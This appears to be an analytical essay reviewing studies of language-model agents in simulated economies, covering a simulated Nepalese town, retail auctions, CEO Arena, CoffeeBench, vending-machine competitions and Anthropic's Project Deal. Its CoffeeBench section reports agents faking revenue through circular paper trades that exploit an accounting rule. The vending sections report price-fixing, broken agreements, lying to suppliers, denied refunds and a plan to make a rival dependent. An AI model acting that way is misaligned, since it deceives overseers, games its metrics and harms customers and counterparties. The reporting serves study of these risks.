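Agents in the foraging experiments take most of what they own from the land or a shared pool. Household agents earn wages, buy goods and save the rest, so a household gets richer only if money reaches it from somebody else. An early example, *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), asked 100 GPT-3.5 households every month for 20 simulated years how willing they were to work and what share of their money they would spend. The study covered inflation, unemployment and output, but it had no firms, so it couldn't follow money from a customer through a business to a worker.

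*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated town of 100 language-model agents, where a ledger records each of their payments.

### A town with a ledger

The town copies Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with its real building footprints and 762 businesses. Most of the businesses have priced menus, which list 3,981 items in all. Each agent has a wallet and a bank account and perceives only what is within 80 metres. Some agents own a business and can set its prices and pay its wages. Agents choose among 19 actions, such as buying food, starting a shift or inviting someone to talk, and each agent decides what to do about every 1.7 simulated hours on average.

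Money enters or leaves the town only through two outside accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. A tourist's money can take the following route:

1. The tourist buys something, and the ledger adds the payment to the business's revenue.
2. The business pays an agent for a shift, and the money moves to the agent's wallet.
3. The agent buys food, and the money becomes revenue again, possibly for another business.

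A researcher can see how far the extra money got by comparing the totals at each step between runs with few and many tourists. Regmi and colleagues checked the ledger with two separate programs, and in every run the change in each agent's balance exactly matched the sum of that agent's transactions. This audit is very thorough for the agents' money but provides less information about the money inside businesses.

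Regmi and colleagues used 91 of 98 runs. Six of the others failed because a third language model couldn't operate the tools, and one had slightly fewer tourists than the preset minimum. They disclose that they planned 30 seeds per condition but the main conditions ended up with nine.

### Twelve times the tourists, the same wages

The demand experiment compares two-week runs at 0.5 and 6 tourist arrivals per hour. Regmi and colleagues call this a twelvefold shock, although the arrival rate doesn't jump during a run. The amounts below are averages in Nepalese rupees, and the third row is calculated by subtraction.

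| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Revenue from everyone else | 201,731 | 203,374 | 1.01 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid to agents | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Revenue rose 4.62-fold, with 1.50 times as many active businesses and 3.07 times as much revenue per business on average. Wages hardly changed, and the small difference is within the normal variation between runs (p = 0.42). Less than 1% of the extra revenue went to wages. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of menu items (some 11 to 13 items), regardless of how many tourists came.

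Revenue rose much less than tourist spending because residents' purchases stayed at about 202,000 rupees (third row). Their wages hadn't changed, so they had no extra income to spend.

Regmi and colleagues conclude that the gains go mostly to owners. But the Gini coefficient of the agents' wealth was 0.671 at both tourist levels, which would be surprising if a few owners had received a million rupees. The Gini probably stayed the same because agents' wealth includes only their wallets and bank accounts, not the money in the tills of businesses they own. It would therefore miss any concentration of wealth through ownership.

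Businesses held 9.8 million rupees when there were few tourists and 14.9 million when there were many. The difference is about five times the extra revenue, and Regmi and colleagues don't explain where the rest came from.

### A grant that hardly anyone spent

In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each after 24 hours. The other 80 had the same tourists and prices, so their behavior shows what the recipients would probably have done without the money.

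After 311 more hours, or about 13 days, recipients still held 96.7% of the grant. Purchase records show a similar result: recipients spent an average of 2,096 rupees after the grant and the others spent 1,896, a difference of 200 rupees, or 4% of the grant. Neither estimate of extra spending differs reliably from zero. Judging by the variation between the nine runs, recipients could have spent up to about 16% of the grant.

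Regmi and colleagues report that the recipients went from 5,229 rupees poorer than the others to a gap of +5,023. The second number is probably the change in the gap, since they also write that the grant closed it. If it were the new gap, the recipients' position relative to the others would have improved by twice the grant.

They contrast the 3% to 4% with human households, which typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. But the time spans differ, as one of the human studies they cite, on the 2001 US tax rebates, measured spending over three months. If the agents had kept spending 3.3% every 13 days, they would have spent about 23% in three months, which is within the human range, but the grant experiment did not run that long.

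### Hoarding, or a town with little to buy

If language models leave money unspent, that would matter for the question of accumulation, so it helps to distinguish the models' choices from the town's limits on what they could do.

Business revenue fails to reach workers mostly because of the simulation's design. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that higher revenue does not automatically raise wages or prices, and that such a system concentrates windfalls at firms "by construction". An owner would have to decide to pay more without being prompted to. Most of the 762 businesses may have no owner who could make that decision, since only some of the 100 agents are owners. In the economy of Li and colleagues, by contrast, demand reaches workers through a programmed formula that raises prices and wages whenever goods run short.

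Workers in the Pokhara town also had little chance to bargain. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limits how many conversations an agent can be in. Agents received the same readable error message thousands of times and kept sending invitations. Owners may have left prices alone out of the same inertia. They called the pricing tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls.

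It is harder to judge whether the recipients hoarded their grants. They could have bought more food and didn't, which is some evidence of a tendency to save. But food is the only purchase among the tools that Regmi and colleagues name, and an agent that has already eaten has little reason to buy more. The 5,000 rupees is also roughly a month's spending for an agent in this town.

How a harness presents spending can matter as much as which model it uses. Li and colleagues print the prompt for one household, which had spent $49,826 in the previous month and had $12,456 left. It had spent exactly 80% of its money, because each household has to choose what share of everything it owns to spend. By contrast, an agent in the Pokhara town has to think of spending, find a business and go there. In *EconSimulacra*, Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) give each household a stress score that rises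 when cash runs short or assets fall, so losing money counts as a problem before the model has decided anything. They ran 30 households for nine simulated days and measured how online posts about pizza relate to pizza sales, not who became rich.

A researcher could test whether the models hoard by repeating the grant in a town where agents pay rent and can buy furniture and tools, or by asking agents each day how much they want to spend. Repeating the grant with a second language model would also help, because every grant run used Qwen3.8-27B.

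Even real hoarding would differ from an acquisitive tendency, because hoarding means keeping what one has rather than trying to get more. When sales per active business tripled, raising prices was an obvious way for owners to try to make more money, but they hardly tried it.

### Inequality present from the start

After two weeks, the Gini coefficient was about 0.67 and the richest tenth held 58% of the agents' money. Regmi and colleagues don't report the starting endowments, but their other figures show that most of this inequality must have existed at the start. The median agent had about 24,000 rupees at the end, so the richer half held at least 1.2 million rupees, while the whole town's wages over the two weeks came to about 260,000 rupees. The ranking of agents by wealth also hardly changed, with a rank persistence of 0.964 between the first hour and the last. In the one run that lasted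 26 weeks, the Gini rose only slightly in the first two weeks and then fell, so it must have started close to 0.67.

Wealth in the town was unequal from the start, so the effect of the agents and the town's rules is the change from that starting point. Over 26 weeks, the Gini coefficient fell by about 0.03, to 0.64. In Sugarscape's gathering experiment, it rose by 0.27, to 0.50. Comparing only the final values would wrongly suggest that the language-model agents produced more inequality.

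Savings from wages may explain the fall. Agents earned an average of about 2,600 rupees in wages every two weeks and spent about 2,000, which left about 600, or 2.5% of the median agent's wealth. If these savings are spread fairly evenly across agents, they narrow relative gaps in wealth, as saving from wages does in Wossnig's economy.

The agents' own contribution to inequality is easier to see when they start equal. *Wealth distribution of simple exchange models coupled with extremal dynamics* (2014) describes a rule-based economy in which every agent starts with 100 units of money and the total never changes. Any later inequality must come from the rules and chance. But equal money isn't enough if agents differ in other advantages. In the Pokhara town, some agents own businesses, and Li and colleagues drew their households' starting wages from a Pareto distribution matched to US data.

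Job rules can also skew the distribution of wealth. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a long-running society of language-model agents that human users can steer, better-educated agents were richer, with a rank correlation of 0.648. The rules require education for some jobs, so one would expect this link with almost any agents.

### Two weeks, twelve weeks and twenty-six

Regmi and colleagues also ran the town for longer with the same number of tourists. In the table, the typical change in rank is the square root of the average squared change, calculated from the published correlations. If 100 agents were randomly reshuffled, the typical change would be about 41 places, and 80% of agents would move to a different fifth of the wealth ranking.

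| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank persistence | Typical change in rank | Agents that changed wealth fifth | Gini | Richest tenth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 8 places | 21% | 0.672 | 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 17 places | 45% | 0.654 | 54% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 20 places | 46% | 0.643 | 51% |

Agents appeared to move little between wealth fifths in the first two weeks, but after twelve weeks nearly half had moved to a different fifth. All four of the 12-week runs had lower persistence than all nine of the two-week runs, which would happen by chance about once in 715 times. There was only one 26-week run, so the variation between runs of that length is unknown.

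Rank persistence falls over time in any economy where fortunes change, so the speed of the fall is more informative than its direction. If it had kept falling by the same proportion every two weeks, it would have reached 0.80 at week 12 and 0.62 at week 26. The actual values are higher, and the share of agents that changed fifths barely rose after week 12. Movement may be slowing, in which case some agents could keep their positions permanently. Regmi and colleagues describe the economy as slowly equilibrating, but one run isn't enough to tell a slow reshuffle from a partly permanent order.

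Long runs also create technical problems that can look like economic results. Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, ran five agents for up to a simulated year. In short preliminary tests with fixed questions, the agents' weekly reflections began repeating word for word after three to five weeks. One of the three main runs stopped after week 50 because the prompt had become too long for the model. In the 26-week Pokhara run, the Gini levelled off after about ten weeks, which could mean that the economy had settled or that the agents had started to repeat themselves. Regmi and colleagues released the action logs, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

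Other researchers want long simulations for different purposes. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that tests lasting minutes or hours don't suit autonomous systems that may operate for weeks or months. *Agentopia* (2026), the project that Luo scaled down, follows 100 agents for ten simulated years and trains the model on a "life reward", a score of the agents' lives meant to reflect human well-being. Ten years is long enough for fortunes to build up, but the project measures well-being and social behaviour, not the distribution of wealth.

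### Replacing the model and removing the memory

Regmi and colleagues then changed one part of the agents at a time. In one set of runs they replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In another they kept Qwen but removed the tools for writing, searching and reflecting on memories. They compared each changed run with an unchanged run that used the same seed, and all the runs lasted two weeks.

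| Change from the partner runs | gpt-oss-20b (9 pairs) | No memory tools (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | +5.8% | +0.4% |
| Median wealth | −22.9% | −4.1% |
| Rank persistence | −4.3% | −0.1% |
| Agents that changed wealth fifth | +62.4% | −9.0% |
| Failure rate of economic actions | +110.4% | −4.4% |

With gpt-oss, every outcome in the table moved in the same direction in all nine pairs. The Gini rose from close to 0.67 to about 0.71 in two weeks, while the other model left it almost unchanged.

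This is not good evidence of a difference in greed, because economic actions failed more than twice as often with gpt-oss, and over a quarter of its replies hit the length limit. An agent that tries to start a shift and fails goes unpaid. The harness also differed, because Regmi and colleagues had to double the reply limit, change a numerical setting and repair tool names before gpt-oss worked acceptably.

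Clumsiness may not fully explain why the gpt-oss agents were poorer. Their median wealth was about 5,600 rupees lower than with Qwen, a gap more than twice the average Qwen agent's wages for the two weeks. Missed shifts alone would probably not lower it that much, so the gpt-oss agents may also have paid out more of their money. If so, the reluctance to spend that Regmi and colleagues describe may be specific to Qwen. *Shachi* (2025) also found that behaviour depends on the model, after running the economy of Li and colleagues with several models and tracking the Gini among other indicators.

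The null result for memory is much weaker evidence. With six pairs, the test Regmi and colleagues used can reach the usual 5% significance level only if all six move in the same direction, so it would easily miss a modest effect. Two weeks is also a short time to look for one, since agents barely change rank over that period even with their memories intact. Memory could matter more over months, when an agent might learn which shifts pay well or which customers come back, but all five longer runs used agents with memory.

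## Language-model firms competing in one market

Business owners in the simulated Pokhara town barely changed their prices when tourist spending jumped. In four other simulated markets, language-model agents told to maximise profit or money run firms that compete for the same customers. A firm's own accounts don't show whether its profit came from new sales or at the expense of its rivals, suppliers or customers.

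### Twenty retailers bidding for stock

Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, gave 20 language models a shop each and 22,500 in starting funds. They ran the market ten times for six rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. A supplier offers 1,000 units of eight items, with minimum prices between 50 and 2,000.
2. Retailers submit sealed bids with a quantity and a price. They see the results, bid again, and only the final bids count.
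3. The highest bids win, and the winners pay what they bid.
4. Each retailer sets its prices and writes a slogan of at most 25 words.
5. Some 200 buyers arrive. Each considers 12 of the 20 shops, favouring those whose slogans match its hidden tastes, and buys from the cheapest one with stock.

A retailer that wins stock can grow. If it buys 100 mid-priced items at 160 each and sells them all at 225, its funds rise from 22,500 to 29,000, so it can spend 29% more in the next auction. Its growth compounds as in the reinvestment models, with stock in place of capital.

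Zheng and colleagues argue that early failure hurts a retailer's later bids, because a retailer without stock has no revenue to bid with. But in their default settings, such a retailer also has no costs, so it keeps its 22,500. An equal share of the stock costs 15,000 at the minimum prices, so the retailer can still afford to bid 50% above the minimum for that share. It falls behind only because the winners can now bid more.

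The evidence for this feedback is mainly a correlation. Retailers that did better in the auctions made more profit (a rank correlation of 0.68), while the fit between slogans and buyers' tastes correlated only weakly with profit (0.16). A model that bids well in every round would produce the same pattern without feedback. Resetting everyone's funds to 22,500 after each round would show how much of the gap comes from the extra money.

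### Did the winners take most?

Market concentration was much milder than Zheng and colleagues' description of the outcome as "winner-take-most" suggests. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.07 to 0.21, the share of the top four firms rose from 0.23 to 0.33, and the HHI was between 0.08 and 0.10. Twenty equal firms would have an HHI of 0.05. The observed range is equivalent to 10 to 12.5 equal firms, which is far from a monopoly, as Zheng and colleagues also point out.

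The phrase fits better if it refers to profit. The following shares come from the published profits and profit margins. Wealth is starting funds plus profit, and the sales figures are rough because they are average profits divided by average margins.

| Share of the total | Largest two firms | Largest four firms |
|---|---|---|
| If all 20 firms were equal | 10% | 20% |
| Final wealth | 19% | 31% |
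| Sales over six rounds | about 33% | about 52% |
| Profit | 53% | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104. Together they made more than the other 18 retailers combined, but no single firm took most of the profit, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was 31%. Wealth was much more equal than profit because every firm still had its starting funds.

The two reported measures also appear to describe different things, the HHI sales and the top-four share wealth. An HHI calculated from the sales in the table is about 0.10, as reported, but one calculated from wealth is about 0.06. The reported top-four share of 0.33 is close to the top-four share of wealth and far below that of sales. A reader who took both as measures of market share would underestimate how much the four largest sellers sold.

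Six rounds are also too few to show how the market would develop. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wealth grew 2.6-fold, but it may not keep growing at that rate, which would take it to about 155,000 after another six rounds. The supplier offers goods worth only 300,000 per round at minimum prices, and profit margins were already shrinking as competition increased.

### Stable leaders and shuffled followers

Zheng and colleagues report "persistent stratification", in which a few models pulled ahead early and stayed ahead, but also that rank mobility remained high. Both can be true because fourteen of the retailers made average profits between −58 and 3,402, so their wealth differed by at most about 15%. One good auction could move a retailer past several others in this group without bringing it near the top.

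A single rank correlation doesn't show whether turnover was general or limited to firms below the leaders. If the top six firms never moved and the other fourteen changed places at random, the correlation would average 0.66. Separate figures for the top firms and the rest would show whether the leaders kept their positions.

The evidence for persistence is also weaker than it looks, because the curves that show a few models pulling ahead are averages over ten runs. A model can lead on average even if other firms win many of the runs. The Gini calculated from each model's average wealth is 0.14, below the reported 0.21. If the reported figure also measures wealth and comes from individual runs, averaging must have cancelled out some of the inequality within runs because different models did well in different runs.

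### Firms that can't fill in the form

Qwen3 30B-A3B, one of the open models, made zero profit because it failed to produce a valid bid in any of the ten runs and so never had anything to sell. This was a failure to follow a format, and it is not evidence about the model's ability to price goods or judge demand.

Stronger models make such mistakes too. Zheng and colleagues print a sample bid by Gemini 2.5 Pro for 110 units each of two items at 51 per unit, and 75 units of a third at 151 per unit. The total is 22,545, which is 45 over the retailer's budget, and any bid over budget is rejected. The model can correct the error in the second round of bidding.

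Market-Bench's measure of auction success gives zero both to a retailer whose bid breaks a rule and to one that bids too little. It multiplies the share of requested units that a retailer wins by the ratio of the units' minimum price to the price the retailer paid. Counting the valid bids and then measuring success among them would show how much of the skew comes from commercial skill. Leaving out only Qwen3 30B-A3B barely changes the Gini coefficient of wealth, because many retailers with valid bids ended almost as poor.

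### Replacing one firm at a time

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to measure how a firm affects the others. Eight firms start with $500,000 in cash and the same stock, and compete for 500 simulated days. Every seven days, each firm's agent can change its prices, orders, advertising, research, capacity and service. It sees its own records and public prices but can't message its rivals. Its conversation history disappears after each decision, so it has to keep notes in a file.

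Customers choose between the firms' offers and buying nothing. Each option has a weight that rises with its appeal, and the share of customers who choose it is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Suppose two firms and the option of buying nothing have equal weights, so that each attracts 100 of 300 customers. If firm A doubles its weight, it gets 150 customers, firm B gets 75, and 75 buy nothing. Of A's 50 additional customers, 25 would otherwise have bought from B and 25 would have bought nothing.

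A firm's score is its final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus the $516,000 it was worth at the start. To find out where a gain comes from, Yan and colleagues use matched replacement. They run the market with all eight language models, then again with a fixed programmed policy, called Rule, in the seat of one of them. The random seed and the identities of the other seven stay the same, and all firms can respond to the change. Let $S_A$ be firm A's score in the reference market and $S_A^{(B)}$ its score when Rule replaces firm B. Then B's private gain is

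$$\Delta_B^{\text{private}} = S_B - S_{\text{Rule}}^{(B)}$$

Its effect on a rival A is

$$\theta_{B \to A} = S_A - S_A^{(B)}$$

and the change in the market total is

$$\Delta_B^{\text{market}} = \Delta_B^{\text{private}} + \sum_{A \neq B} \theta_{B \to A}$$

The main experiment tests one reference line-up and eight replacements with three seeds each, for a total of 27 runs and 216 company outcomes. The averages below are in thousands of dollars.

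| Model | Private gain | Effect on the seven rivals | Change in market total | Seeds in which the total rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116 | 350 | 467 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 132 | −221 | −90 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 134 | 157 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 | −98 | −84 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | 109 | 56 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 | 0 of 3 |
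| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 | 0 of 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 | 0 of 3 |

Sol gained slightly more for itself than Astra did (both are OpenAI models), but Sol's rivals together lost more than Sol gained, while Astra's rivals did better than they would have done against Rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly itself and hurt its rivals much more.

### Smaller losses for the market

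Firms lost money in 145 of the 216 outcomes, and 16 firms went bankrupt. Astra reduced the market's total loss. The published averages imply that the eight language models together lost about $0.99 million in the reference market. The loss was about $1.46 million when Rule replaced Astra and about $0.90 million when Rule replaced Sol.

Yan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the accounts. Sol won more extra orders than Astra and spent more on marketing and capacity. With Astra in the market, rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue. With Sol, they lost more revenue than they saved. Astra's rivals were therefore better off partly because they wasted less, which is different from Astra bringing new customers into the market. Yan and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses.

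The effects also vary a lot between runs. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment twice with one of the seeds, number 11. Adding up the published effects on individual rivals gives these totals, again in thousands of dollars:

| | Seed 11 | Seed 11, first repeat | Seed 11, second repeat | Seed 29 | Seed 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's effect on its rivals | 366 | −168 | 313 | 519 | 167 |
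| Sol's effect on its rivals | −333 | −347 | −320 | 197 | −528 |

Astra helped its rivals in four of five cases, and Sol hurt its rivals in four of five. The repeats used the same random events in the simulated economy, so the swing from 366 to −168 comes from variation in the models' replies and in how the firms reacted to each other.

Effects on individual rivals are even harder to establish. Yan and colleagues highlight four of the 56 pairs of firms as relatively stable because the average effect over the five cases was larger than its standard deviation. If there were no effects and the results varied randomly along a bell curve, each pair would have about a 9% chance of meeting that standard, so around five of the 56 would meet it by chance. The four pairs are therefore not evidence that particular models affect one another in lasting ways.

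### Compared with what?

Swapping in a matched replacement measures a firm's effect relative to that replacement. At seed 11, Yan and colleagues also used a replacement that did nothing, so the firm's initial prices and orders stayed in force.

| At seed 11, in thousands of dollars | Private gain | Effect on rivals | Change in market total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra instead of Rule | 129 | 170 | 299 |
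| Astra instead of an inactive firm | 230 | −152 | 77 |
| Sol instead of Rule | 145 | −333 | −188 |
| Sol instead of an inactive firm | 246 | −354 | −108 |

Astra's rivals do better with Astra in the market than with Rule in its place, but worse than with an inactive firm in its place. Both results can be right, because an active competitor normally takes some business from the others, and Rule may take more than Astra. Yan and colleagues chose Rule's settings in a search with nine firms rather than eight, which may have affected how hard Rule competes. There was only one run per inactive replacement, so the −152 could also be noise. Sol harms its rivals compared with either replacement.

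Matched replacement is close to the test for power described earlier. Sol has some power in that sense because its presence costs its rivals money. But it can't shut anyone out, since CEO Arena has no loans, takeovers or exclusive supply contracts.

The market total also leaves out the customers. If a firm charges less, its customers' savings appear in the scores only as lost revenue. A positive market change therefore means the firms did better as a group, possibly at their customers' expense.

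### A better bargain or a bigger market

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each firm is a language-model agent with $7,000 in cash, and the firms negotiate and trade freely for 90 days. Each tested model manages one roaster in three runs, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 manages the other five firms. The baselines are two programmed roasters, one that follows sensible trading rules and one that does nothing. The benchmark first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision covers newer models.

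Incomes are in thousands of dollars:

| Who runs the tested roaster | Tested roaster | Rival roaster | Both farmers | Both retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 10.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Trading rules | 3.2 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| Does nothing | −2.8 | 15.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

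Sonnet and Astra earned similar amounts in different ways. Sonnet offered farmers an average of 15% less than their asking price and paid about $4 per kilogram, while the other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead is largely a transfer from the farmers.

The programmed trader can serve as the baseline here, as Rule did in *CEO Arena*. Relative to it, Sonnet gained 12.7 and the other five firms lost 3.5. Astra gained 11.2 and the others gained 8.3. Opus gained only 2.4, but the others gained 14.3, mainly because Opus sold to the retailers at low prices. Sonnet therefore ranks first by private gain but last of the three by the gain to all six firms, on which Astra ranks first. These figures are rough because each model had only three runs and results differed widely between runs.

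The bottom row is the clearest example of profit without much value. When the tested roaster did nothing, its rival had no competitor and earned 15.7, almost exactly what Sonnet earned in a market three times as large. The farmers and retailers made almost nothing. Sonnet's hard bargaining also depends on the market's structure, since farmers who can sell to only two roasters can't easily refuse a low offer.

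### Income that exists only in the books

Sugiura and colleagues also tested whether agents would inflate their accounts under pressure. In 30-day runs, they told both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue or lose their jobs. The prompt made revenue the only measure of success and let the agents choose their methods. Astra ran one roaster, and the model running the other varied.

On the first day of one run, Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, with payment due in 90 days. Each firm would book $30,000 in revenue and still have 30 kg of coffee, and no money would change hands before the run ended. Sonnet, which ran the other roaster, refused because the trade had no economic substance. When Astra ran both roasters, the two agents made such trades in every run.

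Other runs had a target of $8,000 in net income. In these, two Astra agents each sold the other 1 kg of raw coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7, so each agent booked almost $12,000 in profit, while the kilogram it had bought stayed on its books at $12,000. This works only if the accounts keep goods at their purchase price, and it became rare once the simulation revalued stock at market prices at the end of the run.

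| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no revaluation | Income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The table shows how many runs had inflated trades. With so few runs, a difference as large as three of three versus none of three would arise by chance about one time in ten. Still, the messages clearly show that Astra understood the accounting rule it was exploiting.

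Reported incomes would show two roasters pulling far ahead of the other four firms, although neither had sold any more coffee to a retailer. Cash would have been a better measure of inequality here, since the payments weren't due until after the run.

The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the target they were given. In the main experiment, agents had to maximise net income but faced no threat, and none of the tested models messaged the rival roaster. Adding one sentence to the revenue prompt, either a warning of an outside audit or a ban on such trades, also stopped the inflated trades between the two Astra agents in all three runs. The agents then sold real goods below cost to raise revenue and lost between $2,000 and $4,000. They pursued the revenue target even when it made their firm poorer, which is hard to explain as a wish to accumulate.

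### Price-fixing between vending machines

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a series of simulated vending-machine businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which the agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year and the score is the average of five runs. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in the same market.

In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covered a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, the agents bought drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, once the others had agreed, charged $2.14.

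An agent can gain in the short run by undercutting the agreed price. If, for example, 120 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal, each of the three agents sells 40 drinks at $2.15 and earns $26. An agent that charges $2.14 sells all 120 and earns $76.80, until the others respond. Sol broke the agreement, but Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

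Reports on earlier models don't show a clear link between misconduct and winning either:

- Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into fixed prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the website Claude World.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier models and also did worse in the Arena, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). That would fit the idea that misconduct pays, but the two models may also differ in business skill.
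- GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. This comes from Sam Altman, as relayed in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), and Altman heads the company that makes GPT-5.5.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes something closer to a bid for power. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and dictate its prices, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." It was also the only model to propose price-fixing in an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs. Control over a rival's supplies would be worth more than a high balance because it could last through a bad month. But the plan doesn't show that Fable 5 gained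 this control, and measuring how much the competitor lost would require a matched replacement.

These agents had orders to make as much money as possible. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that no outside authority enforced any rules, that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena than in the single-agent version. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because an agent without competitors cannot collude on prices.

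Price-fixing can also make both private gain and market gain misleading, because both can rise while customers lose. Suppose three agents together sell 100 drinks a day at $1.75 and make a profit of $25. If they agree on $2.15 and keep to it, they might sell 80 drinks and make $52. All three firms are better off, and their total profit rises by $27 in a matched comparison. But the remaining customers pay $32 more for the same 80 drinks, and those who would have bought the other 20 go without.

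## Agents that buy and sell for people

The language-model firms in CEO Arena and CoffeeBench kept their profits as company cash. An agent that trades for a person passes its gains to that person instead of accumulating them. People's holdings can still become unequal if some have better agents than others. Buying agents can also concentrate sales among a few sellers, even if no seller tries to gain an advantage.

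### An office flea market

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude models trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. It worked as follows:

1. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.
2. Each participant's answers became the instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend.
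3. A program gave the agents turns in random order in a channel of the chat service Slack. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary language.
4. Nobody could intervene until trading ended. The participants then met to hand over the goods, and each received a gift card for $100 plus their sales and minus their purchases.

Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people and items. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't learn which one until they completed a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Counting both buyers and sellers, the average participant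 took part in 5.4 deals.

### What the better model was worth

The table shows the difference between having Opus and having Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
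| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The average price across all four markets was $20.05, so these gaps are 12% to 13% of that average. For some items, the gap was much larger. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

Comparing the same person or item across markets resembles the matched replacement in CEO Arena. The price estimates are less reliable than the number of deals, because an item has a price only if it sells. Opus agents may have found keener buyers rather than bargained better with the same ones, and Anthropic warns that this could exaggerate the effect. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, so much of it probably comes from differences in the items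 those pairs traded.

The price advantage is a transfer from one participant to another. If both sides of a deal switch from Haiku to Opus, the two estimated effects nearly cancel and the price rises by only $0.23. A participant with an average number of sales and purchases would gain about $14 over the week from better prices, but only if the people they traded with had weaker agents.

Some of the extra deals may also be transfers, meaning deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. If Opus agents simply created more deals, an all-Opus market should have more of them than a mixed one. The real all-Opus market had 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199 (the four had 782 in total). This comparison is rough because one of those three was also all-Opus.

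*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) similarly found that the side with the weaker model was at a disadvantage in simulated consumer purchases. Sellers with weaker models made much larger concessions to buyers with stronger ones.

The sample limits how far the Project Deal estimates apply elsewhere. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes both models, and they traded with colleagues using money they were given for the purpose. Anthropic also didn't make the market especially competitive, and a business trying to maximise profit might exploit a weak agent much more.

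### Losing without noticing

In the survey, participants rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were 0.22 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

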